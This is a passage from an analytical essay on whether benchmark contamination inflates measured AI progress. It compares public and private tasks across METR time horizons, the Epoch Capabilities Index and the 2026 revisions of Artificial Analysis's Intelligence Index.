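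If K3.1 Pro passed all nine tasks on which it stated a hidden rule, and would have failed every one without the rule, recall would account for about 14 of the 54 points. Recall could account for more, because the model could list hidden rules for about half the tasks and may have used some without saying so. But knowing a rule is rarely enough to complete a task. Qin and colleagues do not report how the pass rate differs between tasks with and without recalled rules, which would make this estimate more precise.

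Scores on other tests are consistent with both inflation and real progress. K3.1 Pro gained only 5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, and 2 points each on tests of physics and scientific programming. It gained 15 points on a test of business software and 37 on one of computer security, where nobody has reported recalled grading rules. Extra practice with tools could produce this pattern without any leak.

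A comparison with a related benchmark gives more reason for suspicion. In Moonshot's own table, K3.1 Pro beats GPT-6 Astra by 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but trails it by 30 points on Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test of scientific computing. Astra may just be much better at science, so the difference justifies further testing but doesn't prove contamination.

Moonshot does not appear to have replied publicly to the findings. It promised to release the model's weights by 4 November, which would let outsiders measure the model's loss on the hidden tests and compare it with K3's.

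The rest of *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* can't support a claim about trends. The four base models come from four companies, and the researchers tested no earlier version of any of them. On MaxxBench, they tested K3.1 Pro but not K3, so their results don't show whether the drop has grown. The two Kimi models show that one company's contamination problem on one benchmark probably got worse between July and October 2026. Measuring how fast such inflation grows across the industry would require the same tests on successive models from many developers.

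## Long-run trends on published and unpublished task sets

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro came out about three months apart, and most other comparisons of published and unpublished questions cover a year or two at most. Tracking progress over many years requires a measure that still works after models have improved enormously. The two best-known are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which goes back to 2023, and the time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizons go back to a model from 2019. Both measures combine published and unpublished tasks, so neither shows a separate trend for each.

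### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software and AI research. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes about eight hours. METR hired professionals to do most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted

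P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is 50% when t equals h.

The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. Requiring 80% success made the horizons four to six times shorter but hardly changed the doubling time.

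On this scale, contamination that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. Even uneven contamination has little effect on a six-year trend. If it tripled o3's horizon and did not affect GPT-2's, it would account for about 1.6 of the nearly 12 doublings between them, and the true doubling time would be around 240 days instead of 207. Contamination can distort a short trend much more. If the horizon seems to double every four months for a year, and contamination tripled the last value, the true doubling time is more than eight months.

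### Which of METR's tasks are public

METR labels the tasks in HCAST, its main collection, by how much of each is online. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a forum post by someone who wrote one of them, describes the labels, and METR researchers supplied further details in the replies. Together they give roughly this picture of the original 170 tasks:

| Tasks | Number | Time for a person | Posted? |
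|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps of software work) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | No |
| HCAST, labelled fully private | 32 | 1 minute to 30 hours (all HCAST) | No |
| Other HCAST tasks | 65 | 1 minute to 30 hours (all HCAST) | The problem, sometimes the solution too |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 7 | 8 hours | The problem; solutions only in zipped files |

More than half of METR's tasks are unpublished, but fewer than a third of the tasks that take a person a minute or longer are unpublished. "Fully private" means only that METR knows of no copy online. Under ARC-AGI's definitions, these tasks are semi-private because METR has run commercial models on them.

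The contributor worried that leaks could steepen the trend, because a task can only leak into the training data of later models. Some HCAST tasks date from 2024, around when progress seemed to speed up. To check, the contributor repeated METR's analysis on only the fully private HCAST tasks. In this first version, the projected date for models to reach month-long tasks was 2039. METR researchers pointed out that dropping SWAA had removed every task that models older than GPT-4 could do. With SWAA restored, the projected date was mid-2030, only half a year later than with all the tasks. METR's own calculation gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, compared with seven on the full set.

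The difference was larger when the contributor used only models since GPT-4o. On the private tasks, models were then projected to reach month-long work in mid-2029, two years later than on the full set. Taken at face value, this is a big slowdown on the private tasks: from a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, it implies a doubling time of about seven months, compared with four on the full set.

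It is very weak evidence, though. One of METR's researchers estimated that using the 32 private tasks without SWAA makes the error bars on the slope about seven times as wide. The uncertainty grows from about 19% either way to more than 100%, so a shrinking horizon can't be ruled out. Based on 2024 and 2025 alone, the 80% interval for reaching month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. Including SWAA helps in estimating the long-run trend, but it adds little information about recent models, which already complete most tasks of a few seconds.

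The public problems also include some of the longest tasks, which matter most for new models. *How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, argues that solving a few of these tasks through luck or overfitting can noticeably raise a leading model's horizon. All seven RE-Bench tasks are in this group, and all seven problems are public.

### Seventy days on SWE-bench, 143 on METR's tasks

Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from published results on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks and fixes are all on GitHub. For models from late 2023 and 2024, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, it doubled every 143 days for models from 2024. The table shows the horizons in minutes.

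| Model | Release | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

From GPT-4 Turbo to o1, the time horizon grew by a factor of 43 on the public SWE-bench and by less than 5 on METR's partly unpublished benchmark. An inflated public trend could produce this gap, but so could the way task times were measured, which is METR's explanation. Annotators estimated the SWE-bench times for an engineer already familiar with the code. The programmers METR hired were unfamiliar with it, which slowed them down most on the easiest tasks. The estimates therefore make easy tasks look too short, which lowers the horizons of weak models and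 makes the trend steeper.

METR timed its programmers on six SWE-bench tasks to check the completion times it had assigned. It had assigned 3.9 minutes to tasks in the "under 15 minutes" group, but the programmers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of them, with a geometric mean of 33. In the "1 to 4 hours" group, METR had assigned 120 minutes, and the measured average was 132.

These figures allow a rough correction. The two groups are 4.9 doublings apart on the annotators' scale but only 2 apart on the measured scale. Using the measured scale would lengthen the doubling time from 70 days to about 170, which is longer than on METR's own tasks. METR's explanation could therefore account for the whole difference and more.

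But four easy tasks are too few to determine the correction. Their times vary so much that the typical time could plausibly be anywhere from 6 minutes to 3 hours, and at 6 minutes the doubling time would still be under 80 days. If newer models had also memorised more of the fixes, that would steepen the SWE-bench line in the same way. The comparison is consistent with an inflated trend but isn't good evidence of one.

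Kwa and colleagues also gave three models five issues from an internal METR repository, which the models could not have seen. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these issues as the people who maintain the code. The models' success rates were consistent with the rest of METR's results if task length was measured by the contractors' times. So the models did not obviously do worse on unseen work, but five issues are far too few to estimate a trend.

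### The same method in other fields

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applies METR's method to other benchmarks for which the organisation could find or estimate human times. The table uses the preliminary results, which compare each horizon with the one on METR's own tasks.

| Test | Field | Public? | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate science | Yes | Roughly similar |
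| AIME | Contest mathematics | Yes | Roughly similar |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Yes | Roughly similar |
| Tesla's driving software | Driving | Not a set of questions | Roughly similar |
| OSWorld | Using a computer's screen and mouse | Yes | About 100 times shorter |

METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the trends in other fields as similarly exponential but at different levels. This makes it less likely that the fast growth is specific to METR's own tasks. It provides little evidence about contamination, because every question set in the table is public.

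Time horizons may also be meaningful in some fields but not others. On the video questions, METR found only a weak link between how long people take and how often models succeed. If longer questions aren't reliably harder, a rise in a model's score can come with almost any change in its estimated horizon.

### Where METR's scale runs out

METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR (2026) acknowledged that the enlarged set still had relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. A horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, and the set had hardly any tasks of that length with which to locate the drop.

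The scale is also uneven at shorter times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the human times are also rough estimates, because METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's value.

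When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability instead of minutes, they got almost the same curve as METR. The steady rise seems to be real progress on these tasks, even if the number of minutes assigned to a particular model is doubtful.

METR extended the scale on 20 November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Relying on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, is somewhat longer than the 89 days from January, but the tasks have changed, so the difference doesn't show that progress slowed.

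The update also includes work without a simple answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are reason for caution about applying the time-horizon trend to all intellectual work, but they concern a different skill, and results from one date can't show how fast models are improving.

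### One index from 59 benchmarks

Epoch AI avoids depending on a single set of tasks by combining many benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses the values that best fit

expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares benchmarks using models that have been tested on more than one of them. For example, in Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on public AIME practice problems and 19% on private FrontierMath problems. Many such pairs of scores indicate that FrontierMath is harder, so doing well on it raises a model's ECI score more. The scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the difference between those two models.

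Epoch AI now uses 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. It doesn't mark which benchmarks are public, but at least 26 of them (44%) are. These include all 14 with scores reported by developers, such as GSM8K, MMLU and OpenBookQA, at least five of the 13 that Epoch runs itself, such as GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, and at least seven of the 32 taken from other leaderboards, such as Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Six entries, from FrontierMath and the first two versions of ARC-AGI, use unpublished questions, counting FrontierMath's old and corrected versions separately. Many of the rest are hard to classify. They include METR's time horizon, so the two long-run series are not independent.

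The share of benchmarks in the index that are public is a poor guide to how much they influence recent scores. New models all score close to 100% on GSM8K, so it can't separate them and now hardly affects the top of the index. Recent models' positions depend on harder and newer tests, while older models' positions depend heavily on the old public ones.

As with *GIM*, a leak that helps every model equally mostly makes the benchmark look easier, so it hardly affects the index's trend. But if the leak helps newer models more than older ones, the fit may count part of the extra gain as capability.

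Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. Using data up to September 2026, it estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Refitting the index on public benchmarks alone and then on unposted ones would directly test whether public benchmarks inflate the trend, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Epoch offers separate indices for software and mathematics, and has said it plans to let users choose their own benchmarks. An index without public questions would currently have little data for its early years, since few models from 2023 took the unposted tests.

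### Indices and tasks inside the companies

Anthropic has the closest thing to an index built mostly from unpublished tasks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes by Hugo Bowne-Anderson, the company adapted Epoch's software and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. METR examined the company's data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

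Epoch's index showed no such acceleration over the past year. If growing contamination of public questions were driving reported progress, the index with more public questions should have sped up, but the one with fewer did. This is only weak evidence against strong trend inflation, because the two indices don't cover the same models. Anthropic's includes unreleased models, and without the newest of these it accelerated by a factor of 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a pattern of one jump and otherwise steady progress.

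Internal benchmarks are hidden from web crawlers but not from the company that trains the models, which can keep whatever changes raise the score. METR's private tasks don't have this weakness. METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't test these explanations because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

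OpenAI's records of its own research work suggest the opposite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Those tasks are unpublished, so in this series models improve more slowly on unpublished work than on a partly public benchmark. But the series covers only four months, and the work is messier than METR's tasks, which a program can mark. In METR's 2025 study, models succeeded less often on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones.

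Some of these series show slower progress on unpublished questions, but none shows that publication is the reason. The slower series also differ from their public counterparts in the kind of work, how people estimated its length, or the models included, and any of these could explain the difference. Converting everything to one unit wouldn't help much. METR's 89-day doubling time means about four doublings a year, so 14 points on Epoch's index would correspond to three or four doublings, but only if the two series measure the same progress. It would be more useful to run old and new models on a few hundred unpublished tasks, ranging in length from minutes to weeks, alongside public tasks timed the same way. METR's researchers said they would have liked 170 good private tasks for the original study but did not have time to make them.

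## Artificial Analysis's 2026 change to mostly private tests

In 2026, the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis moved most of the weight of its Intelligence Index to private tests. Developers quote the index in their announcements, and Google DeepMind includes it in its results table for Gemini 4.

When version 5 of the index came out on 27 October, the leading model's advantage over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The scores on individual tests give little support to one explanation, that some models had gained points by optimising for public questions and lost them on the private tests. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, gives this explanation in its article *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

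### Nine tests and their weights

The index is a weighted average:

index = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ

Here sᵢ is a model's score on test i, from 0 to 100, and wᵢ is that test's share of the total weight. Version 5 has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category has 25% of the weight.

Most of the scores are percentages. The main exception is AA-Briefcase, in which models work on business projects with thousands of files. AI judges mark the results and compare them in pairs, which gives each model an Elo rating like a chess player's. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score with

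s = 100 · (Elo − 500) / 2000

and limits the result to the range from 0 to 100. A rating of 1,000 becomes a score of 25, which adds 3.75 points to the index at the test's 15% weight. An index value of 50 therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of the tasks.

The weight of private tests rose in three steps:

| Version | Date (2026) | Private weight | Private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June | 18% | AA-Omniscience 12%, CritPt 6% |
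| 4.2 | September | 40% | AA-Omniscience 15%, AA-Briefcase 15%, CritPt 10% |
| 4.3 | September | 45% | The same three, plus AutomationBench-AA 5% |
| 5.0 | October | 60% | The same four, plus FrontierCode 2.0 15% |

When it announced version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said its 40% was double the earlier figure, which implies 20%. But the weights it published for version 4.1 add up to 18% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company said it made the change to make the tests harder for developers to game.

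### What Artificial Analysis counts as private

Artificial Analysis counts a test as private if either its questions or its answers are hidden, so the 60% covers several degrees of secrecy.

AA-Briefcase has 91 unpublished tasks, though they come from only four business scenarios. AutomationBench-AA uses 657 held-out tasks from the software company Zapier, in which a model completes office work across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions on 42 topics and gives separate marks for answering correctly and for not making up an answer.

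CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, counts as private because its solutions are hidden. This is weaker protection than hiding the questions.

FrontierCode 2.0 has hidden tests, but its 132 tasks are changes to real open-source projects. Artificial Analysis gives zero to any attempt that a scanner flags for looking up the solution, which suggests that some solutions can be found. FrontierCode therefore resembles SWE-bench Pro's held-out set, which has unpublished tasks based on code that is online. Without CritPt and FrontierCode, private tests would make up 35% of the weight.

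By the definitions used for ARC-AGI, even the unposted questions are semi-private, because Artificial Analysis sends them to commercial servers.

### Scores before and after version 5

The table compares each model's score on a version 4.3 index with its score on version 5. The later scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 come from Google DeepMind's table.

| Model | Open-weight? | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Change |
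|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 53 | 49 | −4 |
| Muse Wonder | No | 56 | 50 | −6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Promised | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 45 | 32 | −13 |

The two models with open or promised weights lost the most. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released when version 5 came out, went from 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 to 12 points behind. Among models whose weights were already available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 tied for the top score of 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

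The scores changed in October because the tests changed, not because these models became worse. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns readers about this when they compare scores from different versions. The drops may have come from the new tests being private or from something else about them.

### The largest gaps are on public tests

IT之家 highlights two tests on which Kimi K3.1 Pro fell furthest behind. On HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 hard academic questions, it scored 37%, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific computing tasks, it scored 34%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

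Both tests are public, so hidden questions can't explain a gap of about 30 points on one of them. Artificial Analysis marks both as not private in its methodology and links to the questions of one and the tasks of the other.

Version 5 moved 30% of the total weight away from public tests by removing three of them and halving the weight of a fourth, GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents. Only half of that 30% went to a private test, FrontierCode 2.0, which accounts for the whole increase in private weight from 45% to 60%. The other half went to Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public.

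Another 35% of the weight stayed with the same three subjects but moved to revised tests: HLE-Diamond, a new version of AA-Omniscience and a harder selection from CritPt. Only 35% remained on unchanged tests.

GPT-6 Astra leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 11 points overall, and enough component scores are available to divide most of that lead into public and private parts. The last column shows how much each public test adds to the lead.

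| Public test | Weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 34% | 63% | +4.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 67% | 59% | −0.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 37% | At most 68% | At most +3.1 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Unknown | 33% | At most +1.7 |

Astra's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GDP.pdf date from September, but Artificial Analysis kept both tests. If Astra does at least as well as Kimi on HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, the public tests account for 3.6 to 8.3 of the 11 points, and the private tests account for the other 2.7 to 7.4.

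The private tests have 60% of the weight, so they would account for 6.6 points if Astra's average lead were the same on both kinds of test. That is within the range, near its upper end, so these scores give no sign that Kimi does unusually badly on hidden questions. Kimi's average is higher on the private tests (roughly 50) than on the public ones (roughly 40), but this proves little because the tests use such different scales.

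Kimi's fall from 55 to 46 is harder to break down by test, because most of its scores on the removed tests are missing. This rough estimate assumes that the three revised tests had no net effect. The two new tests, on which Kimi scored 25.5% (FrontierCode) and 34% (Terminal-Bench-Science), add 8.9 points to its index. For the index to fall by 9 points, Kimi must have averaged about 60% on the tests they replaced. Replacing tests at that level with FrontierCode, which is private, would have lowered the index by about 5 points, and replacing them with Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public, would have lowered it by about 4.

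### A low score on FrontierCode is normal

The 5 points lost to FrontierCode aren't necessarily inflation either. An attempt scores zero if it fails any check that would stop the project's maintainers from accepting the change, even if the code works. This is a much stricter standard than passing a set of tests, and many models with quite different overall scores do badly on it:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Whole index, version 5 |
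|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.0% | 32 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.7% | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5% | 46 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost more points than any other model in the earlier table. Yet on the private test that version 5 added, it scored 2.3 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon, which leads it by 18 points on the overall index. With 132 tasks, that difference has a standard error of up to 5.5 points, so the two models are effectively tied. But if private tasks exposed inflated open-weight scores, DeepSeek should have scored well below Gemini on this test.

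The result shows that DeepSeek's 18-point deficit to Argon comes from the other eight tests. Argon may just be weak at this kind of programming. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the test, so the result doesn't show that open-weight models match the best commercial ones on private code.

### The same pattern without new private tests

Version 4.1, an earlier revision of the index, works as a rough control because it added no private test. It replaced two public agent tests with harder versions, revised a third and removed a public test that had become too easy. The April scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the June scores from the announcement of version 4.1.

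| Model | Open-weight? | Version 4.0, April | Version 4.1, June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | No | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Yes | 54 | 42 | −12 |

GPT-5.5's lead over the best of these open-weight models grew from 6 points to 11. This 5-point increase is more than half of the widening that followed version 5, and new private tests did not cause it. Google's commercial model also lost as many points as Kimi K2.6. Harder tests of agents apparently lowered some models' scores much more than others'.

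Removing easy questions can widen the gap between two models' scores, even if the models and the secrecy of the questions stay the same. CritPt has 70 problems, and for version 5 Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose two models both solve those 30, and one solves 24 of the other 40 while the second solves 12. They score 77% and 60% on the full set, a gap of 17 points, but 60% and 30% on the harder 40, a gap of 30 points. Artificial Analysis also filtered out AA-Omniscience questions that had become too easy.

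Some older results fit the secrecy explanation better. In April 2026, the best open-weight score on CritPt was 12%, against 27% for GPT-5.5. On two public tests, the best open-weight models scored 36% against 44% on Humanity's Last Exam and 46% against 61% on a set of terminal tasks. In log-odds, the gap is 1.0 on CritPt but 0.3 and 0.6 on the public tests. Open-weight developers may have optimised more for the public tests, or GPT-5.5 may just have been better at physics. One private test of 70 problems isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

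The next revisions did raise the private weight from 18% to 45%, but they are also hard to interpret. Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, MiMo V2.5 Pro fell by 16 points and Claude Fable 5 by 10. The same revisions removed a multiple-choice science test that had become too easy and added harder agent tasks, which could also have lowered the scores.

Kimi K3.1 Pro recalls hidden grading rules on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test. This is the clearest case of suspected contamination, but it barely affects the comparison because the test had the same 10% weight before and after version 5. Kimi's 67% score adds 6.7 points to its index. If it had scored 13%, like its predecessor, its index would be 5.4 points lower.

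The new tests in version 5 measure different work and are generally harder, so the wider gap doesn't show that public scores had been inflated, though dropping the old tests may have removed some inflation.

### Progress on the mostly private index

Scores kept rising after the change. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 when version 5 came out, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it a day later with 59. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is 16 points above the 49 that Google DeepMind lists for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September.

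Some of this rise almost certainly came from the private tests. The public tests have 40% of the weight, so their average would have had to go up by 40 points to produce the rise alone.

The comparison isn't exact, because Artificial Analysis regraded CritPt in November and the two models may have run at different effort settings. But CritPt has only a tenth of the index's weight, so regrading would have to raise a model's CritPt score by 30 points to add 3 points to its index score.

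With version 5, Artificial Analysis released a separate Progress Index for comparing models over longer periods. It places major language models since November 2022 on one scale, using a method modelled on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The single scale avoids treating a change of tests as a change in ability, but the index doesn't separate public from private questions.

### How a developer receives private questions

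When an evaluator tests a commercial model, the developer's server receives every question in full. The developer may store these requests to investigate abuse, fix technical faults or collect training data, depending on its terms. In an agent test, the evaluator also sends the server the contents of files the agent opens and the results of its commands.

A developer could probably find the test questions in its logs if it wanted to. Artificial Analysis publishes many of its prompts word for word, including the opening instructions for AA-Briefcase, which lets outsiders examine the method but also gives developers phrases to search for. A developer could also look for an account that sends thousands of unrelated factual questions soon after a model's release.

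The stored questions would not include the official answers, but for AA-Omniscience, staff or a model with web search could look many of them up. For AA-Briefcase, a developer would have to produce good business documents without knowing the marking criteria. The hidden programming tests stay in a separate environment, so a server running the tested model never receives them.

However, private test material can also leak through the models that grade the answers. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades AA-Omniscience by comparing each reply with the correct answer. GPT-6 Luna grades FrontierCode answers against a rubric. For AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive individual grading criteria along with the work they grade. Unless Artificial Analysis runs these models on another company's servers, some of the developers it ranks receive parts of the answer keys as well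 as the questions.

The three tests with AI judges account for 45% of the weight. The other two private tests avoid this route because programs check the final state of the simulated applications in AutomationBench-AA, and the CritPt researchers mark solutions on their own server.

There is no evidence that OpenAI has used its position to its advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 leads both AA-Omniscience and FrontierCode, the two tests that only OpenAI's models judge, which is mildly reassuring. But the concern about a small developer reading its logs also applies to the developers of the judge models.

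Once a model's weights are available, an evaluator can run the model on its own computers without sending the private questions to the developer. That was not possible with Kimi K3.1 Pro when version 5 came out. If leaks through servers did inflate private scores, they would be more likely to help companies that keep their weights closed, which would make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

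### The allegation about MiniMax

In October 2026, one online analyst alleged that the Chinese company MiniMax had trained its model M3.1 Flash on questions from AA-Omniscience. The claim is unproven, and neither MiniMax nor Artificial Analysis appears to have replied publicly.

AA-Omniscience then had about 6,000 questions, of which 600 were public. A model could therefore have trained on public questions without anyone misusing an evaluator's requests. It could also have learned the same facts from ordinary web pages. An unusually high score would justify an investigation but would not show how the model achieved it.

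Later reports that MiniMax stored links from prompts don't establish whether it trained on test questions. The reports describe stored links rather than stored questions, and even storing a question would not show that MiniMax used it for training.

Version 5 of the index uses a new edition of the test, AA-Omniscience v1.1, with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis says it removed the 600 public questions and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty or ambiguous ones, and added new ones. It does not give a leak as a reason for the change. The new edition can include at most 3,000 of the 5,400 earlier private questions, so at least 2,400 of them must have been removed.

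The new edition allows a fairly good check. Artificial Analysis could compare M3.1 Flash's accuracy on private questions already sent to MiniMax with its accuracy on new questions MiniMax had never received. If 2,000 of the questions were old and 1,000 were new, and the model got about 40% right, the standard error of the gap would be 1.9 points. Artificial Analysis could use the scores of other developers' models to estimate how much harder the new questions were.

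This check works only the first time each developer receives the new questions. M3.1 Flash is already finished, so it can't have trained on questions that Artificial Analysis wrote afterwards. But if MiniMax updated the model under the same name, a later test could no longer rule out training on those questions.

### What outsiders can't check

Private tests still have an important advantage. A developer can train on a public benchmark by accident, but it can train on properly held-back questions only if it keeps an evaluator's requests and feeds them into training, whether deliberately or through a careless data policy. This probably makes contamination rarer, and it makes a proven case more serious.

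The main drawback is that errors are harder to find, as with FrontierMath. Artificial Analysis has had errors in its own tests, and the clearest count comes from a public one, AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions about long documents. In August or September 2026, Artificial Analysis corrected 16 of its answer keys, and outsiders can examine the changes because the questions are online. It also corrected an undisclosed number of questions in AA-Omniscience, where outsiders can't judge whether the old errors favoured some models.

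Its private tests can also be less precise than their task counts suggest. Tasks in AA-Briefcase share files within each scenario, so a model that is good at one scenario's business may score higher on many of that scenario's tasks. Four scenarios make up 15% of the index, so a lead of a point or two could depend on which projects the test's writers chose.

The evaluator may also have commercial interests. Artificial Analysis advertises subscriptions, starting at $3,000 per quarter, to "leading AI labs and enterprises", so it may rank some of its own customers. Cognition, which made FrontierCode, sells coding agents, so it has an interest in how people measure them. Neither fact shows that anyone has altered a score, but outsiders can't rerun the private tests to check.

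Hiding the answers also doesn't stop a lab from scoring several versions of a model and keeping the best one. The CritPt team grants access to its marking server case by case, and any lab with access could do this. The server marks a full set of answers at once, which makes individual solutions harder to work out, but the lab would still see which version did best. Limiting the number of submissions would reduce this problem.

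### Ways to make private tests easier to trust

Truong and colleagues propose publishing a test's design while keeping its content private, which would solve part of the problem. Artificial Analysis already does much of this. It publishes the weights, many of the prompts and marking rules, the software that runs its agents, and sample tasks for AA-Briefcase. Readers can see what the index measures and object to it, as they can with FrontierCode's strict scoring.

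Readers can't tell from a benchmark's published design whether its hidden answers are right, but an independent expert could check a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If a third of the questions were faulty, as the first review of FrontierMath suggested, a sample of 50 would contain about 17 of them. An auditor who knew the subject well enough would catch errors on that scale even with a small sample.

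Artificial Analysis could also report the public and private parts of the index separately. It already publishes component scores on its model pages, so this would take little extra work. Readers could then see whether a company's models do unusually well on public tests. Artificial Analysis would also need to score old models on both parts, to control for differences in difficulty.

Evaluators can reduce exposure by requiring developers not to keep the questions, as ARC Prize Foundation does, and by running open-weight models on their own computers. They can also hold some questions in reserve, off developers' servers. The reserve is useful as a comparison only until they test a commercial model on it, so they would have to keep writing new questions.

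Artificial Analysis could publish private questions it no longer uses, such as the 2,400 or more it dropped from AA-Omniscience. Outsiders could then check the answer keys for mistakes that affected past rankings. They could also test whether models that were finished before the release recognise the supposedly private questions better than new ones on the same topics.
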